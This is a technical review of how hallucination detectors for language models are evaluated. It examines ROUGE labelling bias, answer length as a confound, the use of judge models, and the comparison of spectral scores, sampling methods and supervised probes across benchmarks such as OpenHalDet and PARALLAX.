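The usual form of ROUGE-L is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the answer's words that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the answer contains). *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model's correct answer is a 12-word sentence that ends with that year. Recall is 1 and precision is 1/12, so F1 is 0.15, below the paper's threshold of 0.3. An n-word answer that contains a one-word reference has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), so every such answer of six or more words fails. But the wrong answer "23 episodes" passes, with an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

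Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones are long. Length is then unrelated to correctness, and its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose that every long answer is labelled false, whether or not it is correct. All the answers labelled correct are then short, and two thirds of those labelled false are long. If we pick one answer at random from each group, the one labelled false is longer two thirds of the time, and otherwise the two are equally long. Ties count as half, so the AUROC of length rises to 0.83.

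*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that this distortion arises whenever labelling errors correlate with the detector's score. Such errors are more harmful than errors independent of the score because they can rank a worse detector first. Independent errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but normally leave the ranking of detectors unchanged. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the effect of independent errors. If a random share p of the labels is wrong, an AUROC of A becomes A(1 − 2p) + p, which is exact when the two classes are equally large. With 10% of the labels wrong, AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 fall to 0.74 and 0.66.

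### Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't remove length

Sriramanan and colleagues divide both of their scores by the number of tokens m, but the average itself can still change with m. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Token j then has a weight of 1/j on itself, and the Attention Score is:

−(ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln m) / m = −(ln m!) / m

The table shows this value for three text lengths. The other two columns are for unit-norm hidden states with a cosine of 0.9 between every pair, so their similarity doesn't change with text length.

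| Tokens | Attention Score, uniform attention | Hidden Score, equal cosines | Effective rank, equal cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.51 | −1.85 | 1.65 |
| 100 | −3.64 | −2.23 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | −5.91 | −2.29 | 2.76 |

The Attention Score falls with answer length because later tokens spread their attention over more tokens. The Hidden Score also falls, because each new state has more earlier states that can partly reproduce it. Effective rank rises with length.

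A long prompt weakens the effect of answer length on the Attention Score but doesn't remove it. After a 150-token prompt, uniform attention gives −4.10 with a 10-token answer and −4.54 with a 100-token answer. This difference of 0.44 is about as large as the score gap between the invented and real documentary titles in the LLM-Check example. Real attention is far from uniform, partly because of the large-norm tokens discussed earlier, so the trend has to be measured for each model.

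Whether a score rises or falls with answer length also affects how ROUGE labels distort its measured performance. If long answers have low Attention Scores, a detector that flags high scores will treat those answers as reliable, and ROUGE labels will make the detector look worse than it is. A detector that flags high effective rank would look better than it is.

EigenScore does not explicitly depend on answer length, because it uses one vector per sampled answer. Length can still affect it indirectly, because the score partly counts distinct wordings and long sampled answers rarely match word for word.

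Averaging uncertainty over tokens doesn't remove the effect of output length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines to uncertainty scores against output length for Llama-3.1-8B on translation, summarization and school mathematics. The model's total uncertainty about a sequence rose with length, as expected. Perplexity and mean token entropy, which both divide by length, fell instead, so longer outputs looked more certain.

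### What happens when a judge replaces ROUGE

*The Illusion of Progress* measures how much the choice of labels affects published results. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to answer 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. The prompts asked for the briefest possible answer, either with no examples (zero-shot) or with five examples that had very short answers (few-shot).

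For each question, the researchers generated one answer at temperature 0.1 to evaluate and ten at temperature 1.0 for the sampling methods. They labelled each evaluated answer twice, once with a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They counted refusals as hallucinations.

To check the labels, three annotators read 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The researchers chose the sample to include many answers that ROUGE and the judge labelled differently. The annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80.

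| Label | Precision | Recall | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

In this table, ROUGE found nearly all the hallucinations but also rejected many correct answers. The abstract agrees, but the paper's discussion of the table says the opposite, that ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations. All the figures in the table fit a sample of 70 hallucinated and 130 correct answers, if agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa. ROUGE would then have flagged 67 of the hallucinated answers and 100 of the correct ones, and the judge would have flagged 67 and 24. Both error rates are probably higher than usual because the sample has so many disputed cases, but the judge clearly makes mistakes too.

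The full data show the same problem. The judge accepted 39.0% of Mistral's zero-shot answers on NQ-Open as correct, while ROUGE accepted only 7.8%, so ROUGE must have rejected at least four fifths of the answers the judge accepted.

The next table gives the zero-shot AUROC averaged over the three question sets.

| Score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
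| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LLM-Check's log-determinant | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Under ROUGE labels, answer length in tokens was a better detector than any published method. Under the judge's labels, semantic entropy did best on both models, and its average changed less than EigenScore's. The largest drops from ROUGE to the judge's labels were on Mistral, whose zero-shot answers also had the largest gaps between the two labels. On NQ-Open, EigenScore fell from 0.873 to 0.669 and perplexity from 0.852 to 0.584.

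The paper reports these two drops as 30.4% and 45.9%, but it divides each drop by the lower, judge-based AUROC. Relative to the original AUROCs, the drops are 23% and 31%. AUROC is easier to interpret as a distance from chance, and by that measure perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage.

The log-determinant never did well on average, so switching labels mainly showed how little signal it had in this setting. Even its AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.54 may be too high. No AUROC in the paper's tables is below 0.5, although a score with no signal should fall below 0.5 about half the time, so the researchers may have reported whichever direction of each score worked better. Perplexity also has a higher AUROC than the log-determinant for Llama on TriviaQA under both kinds of label. The reversal mentioned at the start of this report appears only in the few-shot results for the area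 under the precision-recall curve.

Most of the problem seems to come from ROUGE's fixed threshold. Without a threshold, ROUGE scores separated answers the judge accepted from those it rejected with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. In the zero-shot setting, ROUGE did better than BLEU, BERTScore and two other automatic measures. Santilli and colleagues found that the best threshold varies between tasks and depends strongly on how wordy the answers are, so a threshold from an earlier paper may not suit a new model.

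In the original EigenScore results on CoQA, the lead over lexical similarity grew as the ROUGE-L threshold became stricter. A stricter threshold marks more correct answers as wrong because they are long, so a length bias shared by EigenScore and the ROUGE-L labels could explain part of the growth. The growth may also have other causes, and only relabelling the same answers could separate them.

### Length as a detector in its own right

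The few-shot examples encouraged both models to give short answers, which reduced the disagreement between labels. For Llama on NQ-Open, ROUGE labelled 28.1% of the answers correct and the judge 29.2%. The table gives each score's few-shot AUROC under the judge's labels, averaged over the question sets, and its correlation with answer length.

| Score | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
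|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| LLM-Check's log-determinant | −0.19 | 0.31 | 0.648 | 0.641 |
| Mean length of ten samples | | | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | | | 0.671 | 0.693 |

EigenScore follows length closely on both models. Its AUROC is 0.026 higher than mean length's on Llama and 0.019 lower on Mistral. Both scores need ten sampled answers, but mean length needs no access to hidden states. These results suggest that EigenScore adds little information beyond length, although they don't measure that contribution directly.

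The log-determinant correlates much less with length, so length can't explain most of its variation, but on both models it still detects errors less well than the length of a single answer does.

Perplexity correlates strongly and positively with answer length on Llama but negatively on Mistral, so a length correction that works on one model could make the bias worse on another.

The paper also reports an experiment that repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. With four repetitions, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open, from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. The table omits the detector's name, but it is probably perplexity. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity under ROUGE labels in the zero-shot results, and no other detector matches both. On SQuAD, however, the zero-shot value for perplexity is 0.516, not 0.842. The experiment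 provides no direct evidence about the spectral scores.

Repetition can raise the AUROC by changing the labels. The correct answer "In 1813" has an F1 of 0.67 against "1813", but five copies of it have an F1 of 0.18, which falls below the threshold. If the researchers recomputed the labels after each repetition, only the shortest correct answers would still have counted as correct, and the detector would have been predicting which answers were originally short.

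### Does length carry real information about errors?

Length may be a legitimate clue to errors. Mean length still has AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71 when measured against the judge's labels, which depend much less on length than ROUGE does. The judge also tended to mark longer answers as wrong, and the researchers found a similar pattern in the HaluEval dataset. They suggest that a model may add context to keep a false answer coherent, and that an early mistake may lead to more.

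Ielanskyi and colleagues provide independent support. They compared 14 uncertainty scores against the average rating of several judge models. Answer length ranked in the top three in 31% of their question-answering comparisons, while EigenScore did so in 12.5%.

Santilli and colleagues reached a different conclusion after testing eight uncertainty methods on four models and four question sets, with seven ways of labelling answers. Length was competitive under labels based on word overlap or text embeddings but came last under judge labels. They asked the models for one brief but complete sentence, so the answers probably varied less in length than those in *The Illusion of Progress*. The models also differed, so the prompt may not be the only reason for the different results.

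Refusals partly explain why answer length works as a detector on Llama. In the few-shot setting, Llama refused to answer 692 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers counted as hallucinated. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" contains no false claim, but length can identify it because it is much longer than the typical one- or two-word answer. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because length worked about as well on Mistral, which refused only 117 of the same questions.

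The link between length and quality also depends on the task. Vashurin and colleagues found that accuracy fell as answers to mathematics problems got longer, perhaps because harder problems need more steps. Longer summaries were slightly better, and translation quality hardly changed with length. A detector that relies on length could therefore work well on mathematics, be useless on translation, and flag the better summaries as errors.

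A length-based score may be adequate for someone who only wants to catch errors on one fixed task. But counting tokens takes less computation than computing eigenvalues, so a spectral score is worth the extra computation only if it detects errors better than length alone.

### Separating length from error

The simplest control is to compare answers of similar length. In the earlier example with short and long answers, comparing short answers only with each other would bring the AUROC of length back to 0.5. The long answers would drop out of the comparison because none of them had been labelled correct.

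*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies this control to a detector called the Latent Critic. When the answers were sorted by length into four equal groups, the AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each group, so differences in length between the groups can't explain the result. But answers in the longest group ranged from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still affect the result within that group. Among the longest tenth of all answers, the AUROC was 0.865, though this subset had only 31 answers and a margin of error of 0.08. A spectral score might not pass the same test.

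Regression uses all the answers at once. Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts a score from output length, then replace each score with its distance from the line:

corrected score = u − (α × length + β)

Suppose the fitted line is 2 − 0.01 × length, and two answers of 50 and 100 tokens both score 1.4. The line predicts scores of 1.5 and 1.0, and subtracting these leaves corrected scores of −0.1 and 0.4. The longer answer now looks more suspicious because its score is unusually high for its length. Fitting the line requires only unlabelled outputs, so this correction would suit a training-free detector.

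This correction can also remove useful information if longer answers really are worse. For summaries and mathematics, Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and subtract that prediction too. If the predicted quality is 0.8 for the shorter answer and 0.7 for the longer one, the corrected scores become −0.9 and −0.3. The gap widens from 0.5 to 0.6, which restores the part of the length effect that reflects quality. The corrected score is no longer label-free, because fitting the second line requires quality labels.

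Vashurin and colleagues report that the correction consistently improved detection across translation, summarization and mathematics. They tested it on scores based on token probabilities and on the similarity of sampled answers, but not on spectral scores. A straight line can also miss curved trends. Under uniform attention, for example, the Attention Score falls by about the same amount each time the length increases tenfold, so regressing on the logarithm of length would fit better.

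Neither matching nor regression on the score corrects the labels. If ROUGE labels correct answers as wrong because they are long, a detector that ignores length will be marked wrong for accepting them. One remedy is to use ROUGE-L recall instead of F1, because extra words don't lower recall. Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers. Recall with a threshold of 1 agreed with these ratings better than most other automatic labels did, but not as well as two judge models. However, an answer can pass by listing several possibilities. For example, "1812, 1813 or 1814" has perfect recall against "1813".

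Fixing the answer format controls length before the answers are labelled. The few-shot prompts in *The Illusion of Progress* partly fixed the format, and Yeats and colleagues fixed it almost completely by putting each number into the same sentence. Some tasks can be checked exactly, without a reference text or a judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests and writing tasks with constraints that software can verify. EigenScore seemed to do well on the longer outputs of the programming problems, which suggests that its signal isn't only an effect of poor labels. But program length could be related to difficulty, so length could still explain this result even though the labels are exact.

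Data formats also need checking, because a small error in preparing the data can create a large false result. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* describes a Turkish and English dataset in which a wrong setting had cut one model's hallucinated answers to a few words. One judge's accuracy differed by 32 points between the languages, entirely because of these truncated answers. The difference persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 items, which made the false result look more reliable, but the added items came from the same faulty process.

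Judges also introduce noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that, with a single judge, the standard deviation of an AUROC could reach 0.04. The corresponding 95% margin of about 0.08 is larger than many published differences between detectors. The researchers recommend averaging AUROCs computed separately with several judge models and prompts. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten added little benefit.

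They also tested what happens if a researcher chooses the labelling rule that most favours a particular method. Perplexity then ranked in the top three in 44% of comparisons, up from 12.5%, and EigenScore in 25%, also up from 12.5%. Averaging over judges makes such selection harder but doesn't remove errors that all the judges share.

Only human labels can reveal those shared errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring a judge's error rates on a calibration set that people have also labelled. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, the measured accuracy will be 55% instead of 50%. Measuring these rates separately for short and long answers would be more informative for a study of detectors. If the rates differ, length can still distort the ranking. Otherwise, the judge's mistakes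 will mostly add noise.

Similar problems arise when the prompt includes source documents. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that a spurious correlation in the data largely explained the performance of leading detectors on RAGTruth. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces another benchmark with source documents. The benchmark includes three sets of deliberately noisy labels to test how labelling mistakes affect detectors. In the paper's experiments, noisy labels made detection worse.

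## How do they compare with supervised probes and sampling methods?

The papers that introduced these detectors used different models, prompts and labelling rules, so their AUROCs are hard to compare. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested many detectors on the same texts with the same labels. In both, probes trained on labelled answers from the same dataset did best overall, while EigenScore and HaloScope were often close to chance. The size of the gap is uncertain because neither benchmark implemented every method as its inventors did.

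### Sixteen detectors on shared answers

OpenHalDet, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, covers 17 datasets. Eight test question answering, and the other nine cover retrieved documents, summaries, mathematics, science, code, calls to external tools and multilingual reading. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters generated the answers. For each dataset, the researchers trained the probes on 60% of the answers and tested all detectors on another 20%. The sampling methods all used the same five extra answers per question.

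The table gives the average AUROC on question answering for Llama-3.1-8B, then the average over all 17 datasets for each model.

| Method | Labels used for training | Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | All, Llama-3.1-8B | All, Llama-3.2-3B | All, Qwen3-8B | All, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Yes | 0.820 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.693 | 0.689 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.733 |
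| SEP | Yes | 0.810 | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.622 | 0.692 |
| MIND | Yes | 0.775 | 0.757 | 0.755 | 0.742 | 0.757 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI variant | No | 0.737 | 0.696 | 0.679 | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| Self-evaluation | No | 0.716 | 0.697 | 0.672 | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.625 | 0.603 | 0.621 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.620 | 0.623 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
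| ICR Probe | Yes | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.587 | 0.587 | 0.593 |
| HaloScope | For its settings | 0.606 | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.585 | 0.579 |
| CCS | For its direction | 0.555 | 0.574 | 0.567 | 0.603 | 0.604 |

PRISM probes the hidden states that the model produces under a prompt about truthfulness. ICR Probe uses changes in the hidden states from layer to layer, together with attention maps. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct. The original SEP predicts semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer, but Li and colleagues describe training it, like MIND, on correctness labels, so the four best methods on Llama-3.1-8B's questions are all supervised probes. ICR Probe also uses labels, but it did no better than HaloScope.

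Perplexity had a higher overall average than EigenScore on all four models, although it needs neither extra answers nor hidden states. It also scored higher on Llama-3.3-70B, where the averages across seven datasets were 0.80 for MIND, 0.76 for SAPLMA, 0.72 for perplexity, 0.63 for EigenScore and 0.61 for HaloScope.

About 70% of SAPLMA's total lead over perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B comes from two of the eight datasets. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, SAPLMA reached 0.769 and perplexity 0.616. A model can be confident about a misconception, so token probabilities are a weak sign of the error, but a probe can learn from examples of such errors. On SQuAD v2, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, SAPLMA reached 0.887 and perplexity 0.756. Here a probe might also learn to recognize unanswerable questions, which is easier than recognizing false answers.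 On TriviaQA, the two methods were almost equal, with SAPLMA at 0.917 and perplexity at 0.910.

### Where the order changes

EigenScore did best on code. It had the highest AUROC of any method on Llama-3.1-8B's programs (0.721), the only one of the benchmark's 32 combinations of task type and model where it ranked first. It practically tied for first on Llama-3.2-3B's programs (0.774) but reached only 0.537 on Qwen3-14B's.

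EigenScore's highest average AUROC was 0.820, for Qwen3-14B on mathematics, where SAPLMA reached 0.772 and MIND 0.794. This averages 0.677 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.963 on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. The SVAMP result is based on very few hallucinated answers. Nearly all the AUROCs for this model and dataset are multiples of 1/675, which is consistent with a test set of five hallucinated answers and 135 correct ones. With so few, the AUROC of even a useless score has a standard deviation of 0.13 around 0.5. Lexical similarity, which uses only the text of the same samples, did slightly better than EigenScore on mathematics, at 0.824.

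Other tasks favoured other methods:

- On tool calls, SAPLMA reached 0.86 to 0.93, depending on the model, while EigenScore reached 0.61 to 0.68.
- On multilingual reading with Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity reached 0.791, ahead of MIND at 0.751 and SAPLMA at 0.680.
- On summaries, no method exceeded 0.70 on any model, and EigenScore stayed between 0.50 and 0.55.

Small test sets also affect some of the question-answering averages. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the AUROCs are consistent with only 64 pairs of hallucinated and correct answers, so the test set had at most 65 answers, compared with 996 for Llama-3.2-3B. SAPLMA's AUROC of 0.953 on the Qwen3-8B set counts as much in its average for that model as its result on TriviaQA.

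### Is the comparison fair to the spectral scores?

Li and colleagues tested EigenScore with settings that put it at a disadvantage. They averaged the hidden states over an answer's tokens and used the last available layer, although the last token and the middle layer had worked better in the original tests. They also used five samples instead of ten. A version closer to the original might do better.

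The benchmark may have disadvantaged semantic entropy even more. Li and colleagues convert each sampled answer's log-likelihood into a weight with a softmax. If the log-likelihood is a total over all tokens, the weights become extreme when answers are long. Two answers with log-likelihoods of −20 and −30 would get weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the entropy would be almost zero even if they contradicted each other. This could explain why semantic entropy reached only 0.509 on Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics answers, while the NLI variant of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.810 with the same samples. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that EigenScore matches semantic entropy.

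The way the researchers set each detector's direction also favours the training-free scores. According to the appendix, they used the labels of the full test set to decide whether high or low values indicate hallucination, which is why no AUROC in the main table is below 0.5. They did this for every detector, but it helps weak scores most, since a successful probe has already learned the right direction.

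The effect is larger on smaller test sets. On Llama-3.2-3B's HumanEval test set of 33 programs, choosing the direction with the labels would give a useless score an average AUROC of about 0.59. On TruthfulQA, with 154 answers, the average would be about 0.54. The rule also allows the direction to change from one dataset to the next, which a user without labels couldn't do. Some of the lower averages for EigenScore, HaloScope and CCS could therefore come partly from this selection.

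Some published figures also look wrong. HaloScope's AUROCs for the two Llama models match to a hundredth of a percentage point on nine of the 17 datasets, although the models wrote different answers. On Qwen3-8B, perplexity and length-normalized entropy have identical AUROCs on 13 datasets. This is probably because the entropy code uses a single answer's token probabilities when those of the samples are missing. It then computes the logarithm of perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity.

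### Answers embedded in the prompt

*PARALLAX* tests 22 methods on six datasets. All 22 ran on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few also ran on eleven other models. It mainly argues that high scores on popular datasets can come from how researchers construct the prompt. For four of the six datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. The study calls these datasets "teacher-forced", but the problem is that the prompt reveals the answers, not simply that the model processes existing text.

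To measure the problem, the researchers built a text-only control. It represents each answer by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in other answers, and computes the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference. The control's AUROC is 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. If a detector that uses hidden states does no better than the control, its result could come from differences in wording.

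The control is harder to interpret than it seems because it uses the reference answer, which an ordinary detector doesn't have. The printed formula also gives one value per question rather than one per answer, so it's unclear how the control scores a correct answer. A more direct test, using the study's own supervised probe, DRIFT, supports the argument better. DRIFT, which uses differences between the hidden states of four layers, reached 0.96 on HaluEval with the embedded answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

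This flaw is in the prompts, not the questions. Li and colleagues also use questions from HaluEval and TruthfulQA, but their models write the answers, so the prompt doesn't reveal them.

The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. In the HaluBench and RAGTruth columns, the prompt doesn't contain a labelled pair of answers.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
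| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| HaloScope variant | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI variant | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
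| INSIDE (EigenScore) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

P(True) has the model judge an answer, much like self-evaluation in the other benchmark. Most methods scored near 0.5 on HaluEval even though the prompt contained the answers, so this flaw inflates the results of only some detectors.

The most stable finding is SAPLMA's result on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. SAPLMA's AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.94 on all twelve models, with a mean of 0.88, compared with a mean of 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT.

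### Problems with the PARALLAX results

The study's text and tables contradict each other in several places:

- The text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. The table includes 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM.
- A diagram puts the text-only control at about 0.50 on HaluBench, but the table gives 0.77. If the table is right, SAPLMA's lead over the control is 0.14, not 0.41.
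- The text puts HaloScope and MIND between 0.49 and 0.62 on HaluBench, while the table gives 0.67 for both.
- The main table gives DRIFT 0.55 on medical questions, and a table meant to verify the high scores gives 0.89.

The version of HaloScope in *PARALLAX* also differs from the original. The original measures how far each answer's hidden state extends along the leading directions, while the *PARALLAX* version measures the reconstruction error, which is the part of the hidden state outside those directions. If a hidden state has a squared length of 10 and its squared length along the leading directions rises from 7 to 9, the reconstruction error falls from 3 to 1. For states of similar length, the two measures rank answers in nearly opposite order, so the result is weak evidence about HaloScope itself.

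INSIDE's result is probably invalid. According to the appendix, all generation used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token. The ten sampled answers to a question would then be identical, so EigenScore would have no differences to measure and its AUROC would be about 0.50, which is the value in the table for four of the six datasets. However, the main text describes ten random samples for some methods, so the settings used for INSIDE are uncertain.

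The two benchmarks also give very different results on RAGTruth. SAPLMA reached 0.46 in *PARALLAX* but 0.70 to 0.78 in the benchmark from Li and colleagues. One likely reason is that the answers came from different sources. RAGTruth's human labels apply to existing answers by other models, so in *PARALLAX* Llama-3.3-70B would have had to process those answers by teacher forcing. In the other benchmark, each model wrote its own answers and GPT-4o-mini labelled them. This could also explain why log-probability was close to chance in *PARALLAX* while perplexity did fairly well in the other benchmark. The claim that RAGTruth is unsolved for internal detectors is therefore too broad.

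### An AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA

Activation variance measures how much each coordinate of the hidden state varies over ten sampled answers. Like EigenScore, it treats greater variation as a sign of error. On TruthfulQA, greater variation tended to accompany correct answers instead, so the AUROC was only 0.27. Reversing the score would raise it to 0.73, close to SAPLMA's 0.75.

The researchers explain that TruthfulQA's errors are myths that models state confidently. A model repeats such a myth in every sample, while its correct answers may vary more. This is the Stanley Cup problem on a larger scale, except that the detector also rates the repeated errors as safer than correct answers. On HaluBench, the same direction gave an AUROC of 0.82, so no single direction works for both datasets.

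The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the method the paper describes, in which a logistic regression trained on labels combines the variances. Such a classifier would normally learn that low variance indicates error on TruthfulQA, which would put its AUROC above 0.5. INSIDE also measures the spread of samples, yet it has an AUROC of 0.59 on TruthfulQA without a reversal. The 0.27 figure is therefore a warning about the sign of dispersion scores, but it needs a replication with clearly described code.

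The benchmark from Li and colleagues can't provide that replication. EigenScore's AUROCs on TruthfulQA range from 0.517 to 0.605 for the four main models, but Li and colleagues used the test labels to choose the score's direction, so some of these figures could come from reversing the score.

### What each family costs

Li and colleagues measured running time with Llama-3.2-3B on one Nvidia H800 processor, using up to 100 examples from each of four datasets.

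| Method | Seconds for 100 examples | Milliseconds per example for the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0.06 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| HaloScope | 4.8 | 1.93 |
| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 0.20 |
| EigenScore | 433.7 | 7.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI variant | 441.1 | 50.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 74.02 |

EigenScore took almost 100 times as long as perplexity, and nearly all of that time went to generating five more answers. Its final score is about ten times faster to compute than semantic entropy, which uses a second model to compare the answers, but this saves less than seven seconds per 100 examples, or under 2% of the total time. Using hidden states instead of comparing text therefore saves little time when a system has to generate the samples anyway.

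The table omits SAR, another sampling method, which took only 5.1 seconds even though it uses the same five extra answers. That run probably reused stored answers, so its time isn't comparable with the others.

Sampling takes longer with larger models. In *PARALLAX*, INSIDE took about six hours per dataset with a 70-billion-parameter model, while SAPLMA took 0.11 seconds per prompt once the hidden states were available. These times exclude labelling. At the earlier estimate of three minutes per answer, a person would need 12.5 hours to label 250 answers, but the developer only has to do this once, while a sampling method requires extra computation for every question.

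### With no labels

In the benchmark from Li and colleagues, no spectral or unlabelled-data method had the best average score among methods that need no labels. Perplexity did best on Llama-3.1-8B, the BERTScore variant of SelfCheckGPT on Llama-3.2-3B, and self-evaluation on both Qwen models. EigenScore was 0.04 to 0.11 behind the best method on each model. The top methods also benefited from having their score direction chosen on the test set, although a low token probability or a negative self-evaluation has a fairly obvious meaning.

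Neither benchmark tests the Hidden Score or the Attention Score, but perplexity allows an indirect comparison with supervised probes. In *The Illusion of Progress*, LLM-Check's log-determinant did much worse than perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under judge labels, and Vazhentsev and colleagues found the same for the Attention Score. SAPLMA beat perplexity's overall average on all four models Li and colleagues tested, so both scores would probably rank well below a probe trained on the same dataset. The main exception to this pattern is FAVA, whose passages other models had written.

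### With a few dozen labels

A probe can lose its advantage when it has little training data. The timing experiment incidentally shows this because it uses at most 100 examples per dataset, with about 60 for training and 20 for testing. The table compares the AUROCs from that experiment with the full-data averages on the same four datasets.

| Method | Up to 100 examples per dataset | Full data |
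|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.583 | 0.725 |
| MIND | 0.629 | 0.725 |
| PRISM | 0.682 | 0.701 |
| EigenScore | 0.731 | 0.656 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI variant | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.773 | 0.673 |

SAPLMA and MIND fell below EigenScore. EigenScore and perplexity are not trained on the examples, so their rise can only come from which examples landed in the small samples and from using so few answers to choose whether high or low scores indicate hallucination. With 20 test answers, that choice alone would raise a useless score to about 0.6, so SAPLMA's 0.583 is no better than chance. The exact ranking is unreliable, but the drop for the probes suggests that 60 labels were too few to train them.

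*PARALLAX* reports more favourable results. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best performance with 250 labels, averaged over ten random selections of the training data. On HaluBench, the best detector's performance hardly changed with only 20 training examples. HaluBench may be easy to learn because of simple differences in wording, since the text-only control reaches 0.77 there.

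### With hundreds or thousands of labels

A few hundred labels can make a probe the better choice. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues had about 460 training answers for Llama-3.2-3B. The SAPLMA probe scored 0.752 (95% confidence interval 0.676 to 0.820), while perplexity scored 0.558 (0.464 to 0.644). On TriviaQA, the probe had nearly 6,000 training answers but scored about the same as perplexity, 0.827 compared with 0.831. The value of labels therefore depends at least as much on the kind of error as on the number of labels.

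More labels also make it possible to combine several probes. Miyazato and colleagues trained theirs on about 3,100 labelled answers to questions about images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, combining probes on hidden states and attention outputs gave an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.797 for SAPLMA and 0.830 for MIND. Supervised detectors can therefore do better than SAPLMA, but the comparison doesn't include any training-free scores.

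### On a new domain

In all these results, the training and test answers come from the same dataset. *PARALLAX* also trained DRIFT on each of its six datasets and tested it on the other five. The mean AUROC over these 30 combinations was 0.504, almost exactly chance. Some combinations did much worse than chance. A probe trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.307 on HaluBench, so it usually ranked hallucinated answers as more trustworthy than correct ones.

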